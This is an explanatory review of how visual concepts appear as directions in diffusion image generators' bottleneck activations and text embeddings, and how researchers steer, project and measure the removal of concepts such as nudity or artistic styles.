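# Concept directions in diffusion models and their use to remove concepts from image generators

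## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction inside an image generator?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. Many text-to-image programs, including the Stable Diffusion series, work this way. As the network runs, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and some visual concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of these activations. For example, adding one such direction, which is itself a list of numbers, to the activations makes a face smile more, and subtracting it makes the smile fade.

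If nudity or a living painter's style is a direction too, then reversing or deleting that direction might stop the generator from producing it. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) surveys methods for removing concepts, which have multiplied since 2023. The usual targets are nudity, violence, copyrighted characters, celebrities and artistic styles. Most of the methods rely on the assumption, which Xie and colleagues state explicitly, that the network keeps its concepts at least partly separate, so that an engineer can remove one and leave the rest.

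### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator still commonly used for testing, can turn the prompt "an old woman smiling in a garden" into an image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced its design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moving the denoising from pixels to a smaller space. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks an image to a compact grid (the latent) and the other rebuilds the image from it. Most of the data in a photograph describes detail that the eye barely registers, and shrinking the image saves the denoising network from processing it.

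The text encoder, a separate network called CLIP, first turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word, called the text embedding. The program also draws a latent of random noise, typically a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. The denoising network takes the noisy grid, the current step number and the text embedding, and estimates the noise. The program subtracts a little of that estimate and runs the network again on the result, often about 50 times. The decoder then turns the cleaned grid into pixels in a single pass.

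In training, the developers added known noise ε to the latents of captioned images and adjusted the network to minimise ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², the squared error of its noise estimate given the noisy latent z_t, the step t and the caption c. This objective has no term specific to smiles or old age, so any directions for them that exist are a by-product of learning to estimate noise.

Ordinary generation already involves vector arithmetic. As Schramowski, Brack and colleagues explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), the program estimates the noise at each step both with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference: ε̃ = ε(z) + s·(ε(z, c) − ε(z)), with a scale s of up to about 20. A larger s makes the picture match the prompt more closely.

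### Inside the denoising network

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net, a network that compresses image features stage by stage to a small bottleneck and then expands them again. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) describes the bottleneck as roughly an 8 by 8 grid of vectors, in which the top-left vector mostly concerns the top left of the picture. Researchers call the space of these bottleneck activations across all denoising steps h-space. Skip connections bypass the bottleneck, carrying features directly from the compressing half to the expanding half, so h-space never holds the whole image. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the bottleneck activations of two portraits, which switched the genders but left the backgrounds unchanged.

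The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. At each position in the image, each layer computes a query Q from the image features, and it computes a key K and a value V from every word vector. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, so the better a word's key matches the query, the more that word's value contributes to the output at that position. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places these layers at several resolutions of the U-Net. Information about "smiling" therefore enters at many points in the network, and does so again at every step.

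Most newer generators don't use a U-Net. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token, the way a language model treats words. Some of these networks keep cross-attention. According to *TIDE* (2026), most of the leading ones follow Stable Diffusion 3 in joining text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and processing them together. FLUX.1, a widely studied example, has 57 blocks in a row, each of which adds an update to the vectors it receives. It has no bottleneck and so no h-space. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers models such as HiDream-O1-Image that also drop the compressed latent.

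Schaerf searched both families of models for a layer that determines the whole image, by copying activations from one image's run into another's, one layer at a time. No single layer did. Structure, content and surface colour depended on different layers, and the positions of those layers varied between models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

A model's activations change with every prompt, but its weights stay fixed after training. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) modifies the model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W, giving W + αBA, while W itself stays unchanged. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices have width four, the LoRA has 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The factor α scales the change, and setting it to zero switches the LoRA off. A slider is a LoRA, or sometimes a text embedding, trained so that its scale controls the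 strength of one attribute, such as age.

### Directions on a sheet of paper

A vector is a list of numbers. A list of two numbers marks a dot on a sheet of paper, or the arrow from the centre of the sheet to that dot. If a network had only two activations, each partly generated image would be a dot, and a direction would be an arrow u of length one, such as (0.8, 0.6). We find how far a dot x lies along u by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the dot (3, 1), this gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

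There are two ways to weaken the concept u stands for. Subtracting a steering vector moves every dot by the same step along u. With a step of 2, the dot at (3, 1) goes from 3 units of the concept to 1, but a dot that started with 1 unit ends at −1. Projection instead removes exactly as much of the concept as each dot has, using x′ = x − (x·u)u. The dot at (3, 1) moves to (0.6, −0.8), and every other dot also ends up on the line through the origin perpendicular to u.

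Several directions together span a subspace, the set of all their combinations. For example, two arrows pointing different ways in a room span a plane, and projecting out that plane leaves only a point's height above or below it. Each patch vector in FLUX.1 has 3,072 numbers, so projecting out one direction leaves 3,071 dimensions in which part of the concept could remain.

### Reading, steering and removing

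The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. It grew out of work on language, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all of a network's features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because it allows any number of features that are not linear. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is linear has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset.

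For image generators, the hypothesis that a concept is a direction can be split into three claims: the concept is readable, meaning a linear formula can detect it in the activations; steerable, meaning adding a vector to the activations changes it in the picture; and removable, meaning deleting that vector makes it disappear from the picture.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) read the outline of an image's main object from Stable Diffusion's activations while the model was still denoising the image. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that weigh and add up activations. By the last step, the probes' outlines overlapped with the reference outlines at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best score on a network with random weights was 0.30. The outline was readable by the second step, when the image still looks like static to a person.

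A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe detects, so Chen and colleagues tested this by intervening. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same and changed the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output placed the object somewhere else. The object in the finished image tended to move there, with a median overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a baseline. This is good evidence of a causal role but weaker evidence for a single direction, because they computed a new change for each image instead of adding one fixed vector.

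Steering in the strict sense adds a fixed vector, x′ = x + αv, and it can work at the ends of a scale but fail in between. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX.1 for five stages of ageing, from preteen to elderly, and did the same for other graded attributes. The activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between the two extremes. When they steered along that line, the image tended to keep its starting attribute and then jump to the final one. Steering along a curve fitted through all five stages gave smoother changes and more realistic images.

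Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If one axis of the activation space is stretched to double its length, a steering vector's component along that axis must double to have the same effect, while a probe's weight on that axis must halve to give the same reading. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. Projection uses a third kind of object, the line on which a vector lies, and ignores the vector's length.

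The sheet of paper shows why removability is the hardest of the three to establish. If a smiling face is at (3, 1) and a neutral one is at (1, 2), they score 3 and 2 along u. The smiling face correctly scores higher, and if later layers respond to that score, adding u will strengthen the smile. Projecting out u moves the dots to (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). This removes the one-unit difference along u but leaves the dots two units apart, so the larger difference between the faces remains. A better choice of u would merge these two dots, and theorems show how to choose directions so that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. But the rest of a denoising network is not a linear classifier. It can also get the concept from elsewhere, because skip connections bypass an edit at the bottleneck and cross-attention brings the prompt back in at later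 layers and steps.

Deleting a concept's direction can also remove more than intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the directions for different features are seldom exactly at right angles. Deleting one therefore shifts its neighbours too, which is a source of what researchers call collateral damage.

### How researchers measure removal

Testing whether a concept has been removed requires prompts that are likely to produce it. For unsafe content the standard set is I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues compiled from prompts written by real users. They searched an online collection using 26 keywords in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content, and collected 4,703 distinct prompts. An automatic text filter rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, but detectors classed 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated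 from them as inappropriate. Many of the prompts are implicit, meaning they suggest a concept without naming it, so a list of banned words catches few of them.

The next step is to run a detector, which for nudity is usually NudeNet. It marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. The totals depend heavily on its settings. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports 1,042 detections on I2P for an unmodified generator, of which 711 are armpits, bellies and feet. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) excludes those classes, uses a confidence threshold of 0.75, and reports 209 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Other 2026 papers use thresholds from 0.45 (*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*) to 0.8 (*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*). Some papers count images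 and others count body parts, in which case one image can add several to the total. A claim such as "80% less nudity" therefore means little unless the paper also gives the classes, threshold and counting method.

NudeNet also misses nude images and flags images that contain no nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on labelled images, about 99% of the images NudeNet flagged were nude, but it caught only 50 to 57% of the nude images. A count of zero can therefore miss many nude images. *VisualErase* (2026) reports false alarms. After an attempt to bring nudity back in an edited model, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images, but a stricter check found no recognisable anatomy in any of them. The two results are probably compatible because the tests differed. Liu and colleagues used ordinary photographs and the output of an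 unmodified generator, while an edited model may produce half-suppressed, ambiguous shapes. *VisualErase* also used a low threshold of 0.45.

Q16, a broader detector of inappropriate images, did worse in the same trial, catching under 6% of the generated nude images. Some researchers use multimodal language models as judges. *GEM* (2026) does this for concepts such as Pikachu, which have no established classifier. Human checks remain small. In *SHIFT* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 images per concept without knowing which came from the steered model.

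Checking whether an artistic style has been erased requires a classifier trained on paintings. Liu and colleagues found that the commonly used one misses many Van Gogh-style images from outside its training collection, which makes any method that claims to have erased Van Gogh look more effective than it is. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models* counts a style as present if it is among the classifier's ten best guesses, which is a stricter test of erasure than counting only the top guess. The names of the scores can also mislead. The "erasure success rate" in the survey by Xie and colleagues is the share of images that still show the concept, so lower is better, while other papers report an "erasure rate" for which higher is better.

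Two other measures assess how well the edit preserved the rest of the model's output. The CLIP score measures the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and its prompt, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Neither reliably shows whether a concept has been removed. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that CLIP scores for images with and without the erased concept overlap heavily. FID can also differ from human judgement. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, it worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 under their strongest safety setting, yet about 64% of users rated the resulting images as good as the originals or better.

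An average over thousands of everyday captions can also miss damage to a narrow set of concepts. Xie and colleagues give the example of erasing "English Springer Spaniel" and damaging dogs in general, which would barely change the overall FID. A model that returned a black rectangle for every unsafe prompt would get a perfect score from any detector, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* warns that a low flag rate alone does not show that the requested scene was preserved.

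## What is the evidence for concept directions in the U-Net bottleneck?

Researchers knew of concept directions in image generators before diffusion models became popular. A GAN, an older kind of generator, makes an image in one pass from a single vector, and moving that vector in a fixed direction makes the same change to any image, such as adding a smile. A diffusion model instead starts from noise with as many numbers as the image, and adjusting that noise to add a smile tends to distort the picture.

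Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed the U-Net's bottleneck as a substitute and named it h-space. They left the trained network unchanged and added vectors to its bottleneck activations while it ran, which made faces in the images smile, look younger or resemble a Pixar character. Later editing methods, including *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), build on their procedure.

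### How the bottleneck edit works

At each step, the network's noise estimate has two uses. The program first subtracts the noise to predict the finished image, P_t. It then adds some of the noise back, a term called D_t, to get an image slightly cleaner than the last one:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

Here α_t measures how much of the original image remains at step t. Suppose we add a vector Δε to the noise estimate to push the image towards a smile. This changes P_t one way and D_t the other way by almost the same amount, so the two changes nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues derived what is left over:

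Δx = [√(1 − α_t − β_t) − √(1 − α_t)] / √(1 − β_t) · Δε

where β_t is the small amount of noise belonging to that step. With α_t = 0.5 and β_t = 0.001, only about 0.0007 of the shift survives.

Their asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, avoids the cancellation by running the network twice at each step. The first run adds a vector Δh_t at the bottleneck, and the program uses the resulting noise estimate only to compute P_t, the predicted clean image. The second run is unmodified, and the program uses its estimate to compute D_t, the noise it adds back. The edit therefore moves the predicted clean image towards the smile without changing the added noise.

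This asymmetry is useful but not essential. Haas and colleagues let the bottleneck vector affect both terms, which needs only one U-Net run per step, and their edits still worked. Asyrp amplified the edits, but rescaling the vector gave very similar pictures. The cancellation result covers only a single step. Small changes that remain after cancellation can add up over many steps, which probably explains why the simpler method works.

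To find Δh_t for a smile, Kwon and colleagues took the difference between the CLIP embeddings of "smiling face" and "face", and trained the edit so that the picture's CLIP embedding moved in the same direction. A second term in the training objective penalised unnecessary changes to the picture. Optimising a separate vector for every step was slow, so they trained a small network to compute Δh_t from the current bottleneck activations and the step number. Training the network took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, using 1,000 images.

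They applied the edit only in the early steps, when the main content of the picture forms. The steps count down from 1,000. The edit for a smile stopped at step 513, while the edit that turned a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait continued until step 321.

They also trained the same kind of edit on the U-Net's other layers. Edits to the first six layers had hardly any visible effect. Edits to the layers just before and after the bottleneck could produce the desired change but were hard to tune, and edits to later layers caused severe artefacts. The bottleneck worked best, but the results from the layers next to it suggest that it isn't the only place where such edits are possible.

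### Does one vector work on every image?

The small network computes a new shift for each image, so its successful edits alone don't show that a smile corresponds to a fixed direction. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran separate tests of four properties.

The most important evidence is that the same vector has the same effect on different images, a property called homogeneity. A smile vector optimised in the bottleneck for one face also made other faces smile. A vector optimised in the same way for the noise estimate distorted the other faces. Averaging the bottleneck shifts from 20 random images gave a vector that worked almost as well as the individual ones.

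Scaling the vector up and down gave evidence of linearity. The smile grew gradually with the scale, and a negative scale reduced it, although the edit had been trained only in the positive direction. Adding the vectors for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" together changed all three attributes.

In a robustness test, random vectors as long as the smile vector produced realistic faces with small changes when added at the bottleneck, but severely distorted the image when added to the noise estimate. Even at triple the length, random vectors at the bottleneck gave varied but realistic pictures.

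The fourth property is consistency across timesteps. Kwon and colleagues averaged the smile shifts over all the edited steps and added the average at each of those steps in place of the step's own shift. The results were similar, apart from slight differences in details such as hair. The agreement was weaker for attributes far from the training data, such as painting styles, and the individual shifts drifted further from the average as generation went on.

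These tests support the claim that a fixed vector can steer some facial attributes, but the evidence is mainly example pictures, with no count of how often the vector failed. In the paper's user study, 80 participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. They preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial attributes and 63% for unfamiliar ones such as Pixar. The study is good evidence of editing quality, but it didn't test fixed vectors, because those edits used the small network's image-specific shifts.

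### Directions found without a text description

CLIP guided the search in these experiments, so the researchers had to name each attribute in advance. Haas and colleagues looked for directions without naming attributes first. They used a model trained on celebrity portraits. Its bottleneck at each step is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, or 32,768 in total.

Researchers generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every step, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Several of the leading directions corresponded to head pose, gender, age and smiling. A person had to name these directions by looking at the edited faces.

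As a control, they added random vectors of the same length as the principal components. These barely changed the face at moderate strength and quickly ruined the image at higher strength. This rules out the possibility that adding any large enough vector at the bottleneck would produce a meaningful edit. It also qualifies the robustness that Kwon and colleagues reported, since images stay realistic under random changes only up to some limit.

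Principal components describe variation across many faces, so they mostly capture changes to the whole face. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues analysed one image at a time using the Jacobian, a matrix of how much a small change in each bottleneck activation changes each output of the network. Its leading singular vectors are the bottleneck directions that alter the predicted image most. Calculating the full matrix takes too much computation, so they started from random vectors and repeatedly multiplied them by the Jacobian and its transpose. This turns the vectors towards the leading directions and avoids having to store the matrix.

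The resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. Restricting the calculation to a marked region confined the edits to it. Each direction came from one face but had a similar effect on others.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) also searched the bottleneck without labels and kept Asyrp for the early editing steps.

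### Labelled directions and their side effects

A more direct method starts with examples. Haas and colleagues ran classifiers on generated faces to score 40 attributes as well as head pose, and picked the highest- and lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. The direction is the average difference between the two groups:

v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

A few labelled faces were enough to find a working smile direction in h-space, the space of the U-Net's bottleneck activations. Getting a similar result with the starting noise instead took more than 200. The method also worked with photographs of real people making different expressions.

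These directions had large side effects. Glasses may be correlated with age in the celebrity portraits, in which case the average difference between faces with and without glasses includes an age difference. Haas and colleagues corrected for this by projection. For example, they removed the glasses direction's component along the age direction.

They then tested five attributes on 100 random faces, repeated the experiment ten times, and scored the changes with CLIP. The table shows each direction's mean effect on its own attribute and its largest effect on any of the other four.

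| Direction | Intended effect, before → after projection | Largest side effect before | Largest side effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 (age) | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.58 (age) | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.13 (smile) |

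Before projection, the glasses direction changed apparent age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection reduced the largest side effect in every row, but it also weakened the age and gender edits. It made one side effect worse, raising the glasses direction's effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36. Directions at right angles in h-space can evidently still affect each other's attributes in the picture. Some of this may come from the scorer, since CLIP's own associations between hats, glasses and age also affect the numbers.

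This experiment used projection to subtract from one direction its component along another. It did not remove a concept from an image's activations, so it does not test whether the concept can be removed.

### A curved space with partly shared directions

The bottleneck activations depend on the noisy image that enters the network at each step. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) searched for the small change to a given noisy image that moves these activations most, then for the next strongest change at right angles to the first. These directions are local, meaning that each belongs to one image at one step. When the researchers changed the noisy image along them, the finished faces differed in gender, age or expression. Changes at the first step affected coarse features such as hair length, and changes halfway through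 generation affected make-up and wrinkles.

Park and colleagues compared 100 images at the first step to see whether different images share these directions. The strongest directions in one image had close matches in the others, far closer than those between random directions. Averaging the matching directions gave global directions that produced the same kind of change in different faces.

The overlap shrinks later in generation. At the first step, a few directions dominate and about 25 describe most of the bottleneck's response, while late in the process it takes about 100. A second paper, *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), found that the local directions of different images grow further apart as generation proceeds. Directions at different steps resembled each other in models trained on faces or flowers, but not in those trained on ImageNet,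 a collection of photographs of many kinds of object. Using a single vector across images and steps is therefore most plausible early in generation and for a narrow set of subjects.

The first paper also found that the space of noisy images is curved. The researchers moved between the images in 50 random pairs along different routes and measured how much the local directions turned. In a flat space, straight lines would involve the least turning, but here they involved the most, with an average score of 10.29, compared with 7.69 for arcs and 5.98 for routes that followed the local directions.

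That result concerns the noisy images. For the bottleneck, Park and colleagues assumed flat geometry, citing the linear behaviour that Kwon and colleagues had observed. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises the approach as limited by this assumption. The curvature measurements don't confirm that h-space is flat, because the analysis assumes it.

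Two studies also disagree about principal components. Haas and colleagues found that they gave clean, interpretable edits, while Park and colleagues reported that they caused severe distortion or mixed attributes. The experiments differed in several ways. For example, Park and colleagues summed the bottleneck over all its grid positions, which discards information about where things are in the picture. Their own directions were not always clean either, and one that lengthened a man's hair also turned him into a woman.

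### Evidence from text-to-image models

Most of these experiments used models that take no text prompts and were trained on one kind of picture. When Park and colleagues applied their method to Stable Diffusion, which takes prompts, they found fewer meaningful directions, and some caused abrupt changes. Each prompt had its own global directions, such as one that zoomed out. In their second paper, they found that similar prompts give similar local directions, and that the prompt's influence on these directions weakens as generation proceeds. A direction found with one prompt may therefore fail with a very different one, which matters for removing a concept that users can request in many ways.

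In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) used prompts to label h-space directly. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a prompt and used the bottleneck activations as the vector for that text. Activations from an ordinary run were too noisy and changed too much from step to step, so the researchers added a LoRA trained so that the model could predict the finished image in a single step, and recorded the activations during that prediction.

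They then measured gender stereotypes in ten professions. For "a doctor", they took the distance from its vector to that of "a female doctor" and subtracted the distance to that of "a male doctor". A positive score means the unmarked prompt is closer to the male version. Teacher scored almost zero, and 58% of the pictures for that prompt showed women, according to CLIP. Pilot scored 0.047, and fewer than 2% of its pictures showed women. Higher scores generally went with fewer women, but doctor scored slightly higher than chef even though 45% of the doctors were women, compared with 12% of the chefs. Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, showed the same general trend.

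This is some of the best quantitative evidence that information about a concept can be read from h-space in a text-to-image model. It is weaker evidence that the bottleneck vectors cause the concept to appear in the picture, because the prompt affects both. To test causation, Zeng and colleagues subtracted the vector for "a portrait of a man" from that for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference at the bottleneck. This changed images of a king, a farmer and a scientist into images of women, but they showed only a few examples.

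The method also found groupings that nobody had asked about. Among the vectors for captions of 24,700 food photographs, one cluster had only square plates in common, and another contained rectangular plates. In one example, subtracting the average square-plate vector removed features of the square plate and kept the rest of the picture.

Artistic style is a harder case, because Kwon and colleagues found that bottleneck edits seldom changed an image's overall style. However, in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed 500 paintings by Van Gogh and 500 by Monet through Stable Diffusion 1.4 at several noise levels and plotted the bottleneck activations in two dimensions. The two painters' works formed separate clusters at every noise level.

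The plots used t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points together but doesn't preserve straight lines or large distances. Separate clusters in such a plot are consistent with a single style direction but don't prove that one exists. The two artists also painted different subjects, so some of the separation may come from subject matter rather than brushwork and colour.

To add a style, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained a small network on between 500 and 1,800 works by one artist, always with the prompt "A painting". At each step, the network uses the current bottleneck activations to compute an offset to add to them. The resulting Van Gogh images scored 0.297 on a measure of variety, close to the 0.335 for his real paintings. Stable Diffusion prompted with his name scored 0.178 and tended to repeat a few famous works. So a bottleneck edit can add much of an artist's style. But the offset varies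 with the image, as in Asyrp, and the researchers did not test whether subtracting it would remove the style.

### What the bottleneck leaves out

A swap test by Haas and colleagues switched the genders of two portraits but not their backgrounds, which shows that part of the picture lies outside h-space. They left the starting noise and all the random noise added later unchanged, so the background evidently came from that noise through the skip connections.

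This limits what a bottleneck edit can remove. Asyrp works well on high-level features of the main subject, such as a smile. Kwon and colleagues found that it seldom changes peripheral objects, so a logo or a weapon in the background may be much harder to remove. Even for the main subject, the early steps leave traces in the noisy image, and these traces enter the later steps through the skip connections as well as the bottleneck.

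The training data also favours the hypothesis. Most of the clearest results come from portraits cropped so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. A bottleneck vector has separate numbers for each cell of the 8 by 8 grid, so a smile vector can act on the cells where the mouth usually is. In a street scene, the same vector could miss the mouth. When Haas and colleagues repeated their unsupervised search on models trained on churches and bedrooms, the directions changed the images but were harder to interpret.

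In a model trained on ImageNet, Kwon and colleagues found no single region of h-space for "orange". One orange, several oranges, a cut orange and a single segment all had different representations, so the researchers had to collect similar pictures before learning an edit. Blocking a broad category such as nudity or violence could pose the same problem on a larger scale.

None of these studies deleted a concept's direction from the activations and then checked, over a large set of prompts, whether the concept still appeared. The closest they came was subtracting a direction, as with the negative smile and the square plate. Other researchers have since trained bottleneck vectors to make generated images safer.

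The results also don't transfer directly to diffusion transformers, which lack a bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether transformers have a comparable space.

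## Do text embeddings contain directions for visual concepts?

Diffusion transformers and U-Nets both take a prompt, so researchers can look for concept directions in the text embedding with either. Adding a fixed vector to the embedding of one word can make a person look older or a car look more expensive. Removing a concept from the embedding is harder, because the encoder copies information about each word into many other vectors.

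### What a prompt becomes

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 always produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. The first vector represents a start marker, the next ones represent the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), and the rest represent end markers. "An old man" gives one start vector, three word vectors and 73 end vectors. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) runs two CLIP encoders and joins their outputs, which gives 2,048 numbers per token.

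CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so the vector for each word also reflects the words before it. The vector for "person" carries information about age in "an old person", but nothing about sunglasses in "a person wearing sunglasses", because "sunglasses" comes later. The end vectors come after the whole prompt and can carry information about all of it.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, showed that these end vectors also carry information about objects named in the prompt. Stable Diffusion often draws glasses when given the prompt "a man without glasses". Setting the vector for "glasses" to zero did not remove them, and neither did setting all the end vectors to zero. Doing both removed the glasses but often changed other parts of the picture.

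The end vectors are also highly redundant. In a test on 100 images, Li and colleagues reduced them to combinations of about eight directions and still got almost the same pictures. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that masking any single vector other than the start marker barely affects the image. This may explain why Schaerf judged the end vector irrelevant to the final picture, since changing only that vector may have little visible effect if the word vectors contain the same information.

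When a prompt implies a concept without naming it, the end vectors can determine whether the concept appears in the image. *TRCE* (2025) used a prompt for a person without clothes and blocked the end vectors' influence in the cross-attention layers. The model drew a clothed person when all the end vectors were blocked, but leaving one or two active brought the nudity back.

Li and colleagues tried to remove the shared information directly. They stacked the vector for "glasses" and all the end vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by strength. Deleting the two strongest directions removed the glasses, while deleting the 70 weakest left them in place. Their final method shrinks each strength σ to σe^(−σ), so a strength of 3 falls to about 0.15 while a strength of 0.1 hardly changes. It then adjusts the embedding during generation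 to protect the rest of the prompt. This is good evidence that the information is concentrated in a few directions, but because those directions come from one prompt's vectors, it doesn't establish a single glasses direction for every prompt.

### From "young person" minus "old person" to a direction

The prompts "a young person" and "an old person" differ in one adjective, and the encoder passes that adjective's meaning on to the vector for "person". Subtracting one "person" vector from the other should therefore cancel most of what they share and leave a direction for age. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) provides some independent support for this kind of arithmetic, finding that a diffusion model can interpret the sum of several token vectors as a combination of their meanings.

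Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, tested the idea mainly on SDXL. They calculated

Δe = E(P₊)[S] − E(P)[S]

where E is the text encoder, P is a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a car", P₊ is the same prompt with an adjective such as "expensive", and [S] picks out the vector for the subject, here "car". They averaged this difference over many pairs of prompts. To use it, they replaced the subject's vector e[S] with e[S] + λΔe and left every other vector alone. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the change.

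These raw differences worked without training but had side effects. For example, a direction for the price of a car also turned the car to face the other way. An earlier version of the paper (2024) compared the raw differences with learned directions. The two did about equally well at strengthening an attribute, but the raw differences tended to change much of the picture when used to weaken one. This suggests they may work poorly for concept removal, which relies on weakening.

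A raw difference also can't capture attributes that have to come after the noun. The vector for "person" is identical in "a person" and "a person wearing sunglasses", so subtracting one from the other gives zero.

### Learning the direction from the denoiser

To get cleaner directions, Baumann and colleagues used the denoising network to identify the visual change an adjective causes. They generated an image from a neutral prompt, added noise, and ran the network on it twice, once with the neutral prompt and once with the adjective. The difference between the two noise estimates, Δε̃, describes how the adjective would change that image. For attributes with an opposite, such as "old" and "young", they used the difference between the two adjectives' estimates instead.

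They then trained Δe to reproduce this change by minimising

‖(ε + λΔε̃) − ε_θ(x_t | e + λΔe, t)‖²

where ε is the noise they had added, x_t is the noisy image, and the vector λΔe is added only at the subject's position. The network's weights stayed fixed, so the only thing to learn was a vector of 2,048 numbers. The calculation sends the error backwards through the network to find how the vector should change. Most directions had nearly converged within ten training steps.

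The researchers varied λ between −5 and 5 during training. Without this variation, unwanted changes to the image tripled. But varying λ also rewards vectors whose effects are proportional to λ, so the smooth scaling of the learned directions is partly a product of the training objective. The raw differences are better evidence that the encoder already contains such directions, since nobody trained them to scale smoothly.

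Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a fixed direction in the noise estimate could replace the text direction. They averaged Δε̃ over images or over steps, but neither average matched the change needed for a given image as well as the text direction did. The same text vector evidently makes the network change each picture differently.

### Editing one person in a scene

Because the vector is added to one word, it can target one subject. With the prompt "a close-up photo of a man and a woman sitting on a bench", adding the age direction to "man" makes him older and leaves the woman mostly unchanged. Baumann and colleagues measured this selectivity in 50 scenes with two people. They divided the change in the target person, as scored by CLIP, by the change in the other person, so a higher ratio means a more selective edit.

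They also used a face recognition model to measure how much an edit changed the person's identity, and LPIPS, a metric of perceived difference, to measure how much it changed the whole picture. They divided both measurements by the size of the age change, so lower numbers mean fewer side effects. The table compares their directions with an ordinary adjective, Concept Sliders (a LoRA method), and AdapEdit, which controls the attention layers to keep the rest of the picture stable.

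| Method | Selectivity | Identity change | Whole-image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective in the prompt | 4.14 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Concept Sliders | not selective | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Raw difference | 2.38 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Learned direction, every step | 3.47 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Learned direction, after the first 20% of steps | 3.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| AdapEdit | 6.92 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Learned direction with AdapEdit | 6.46 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

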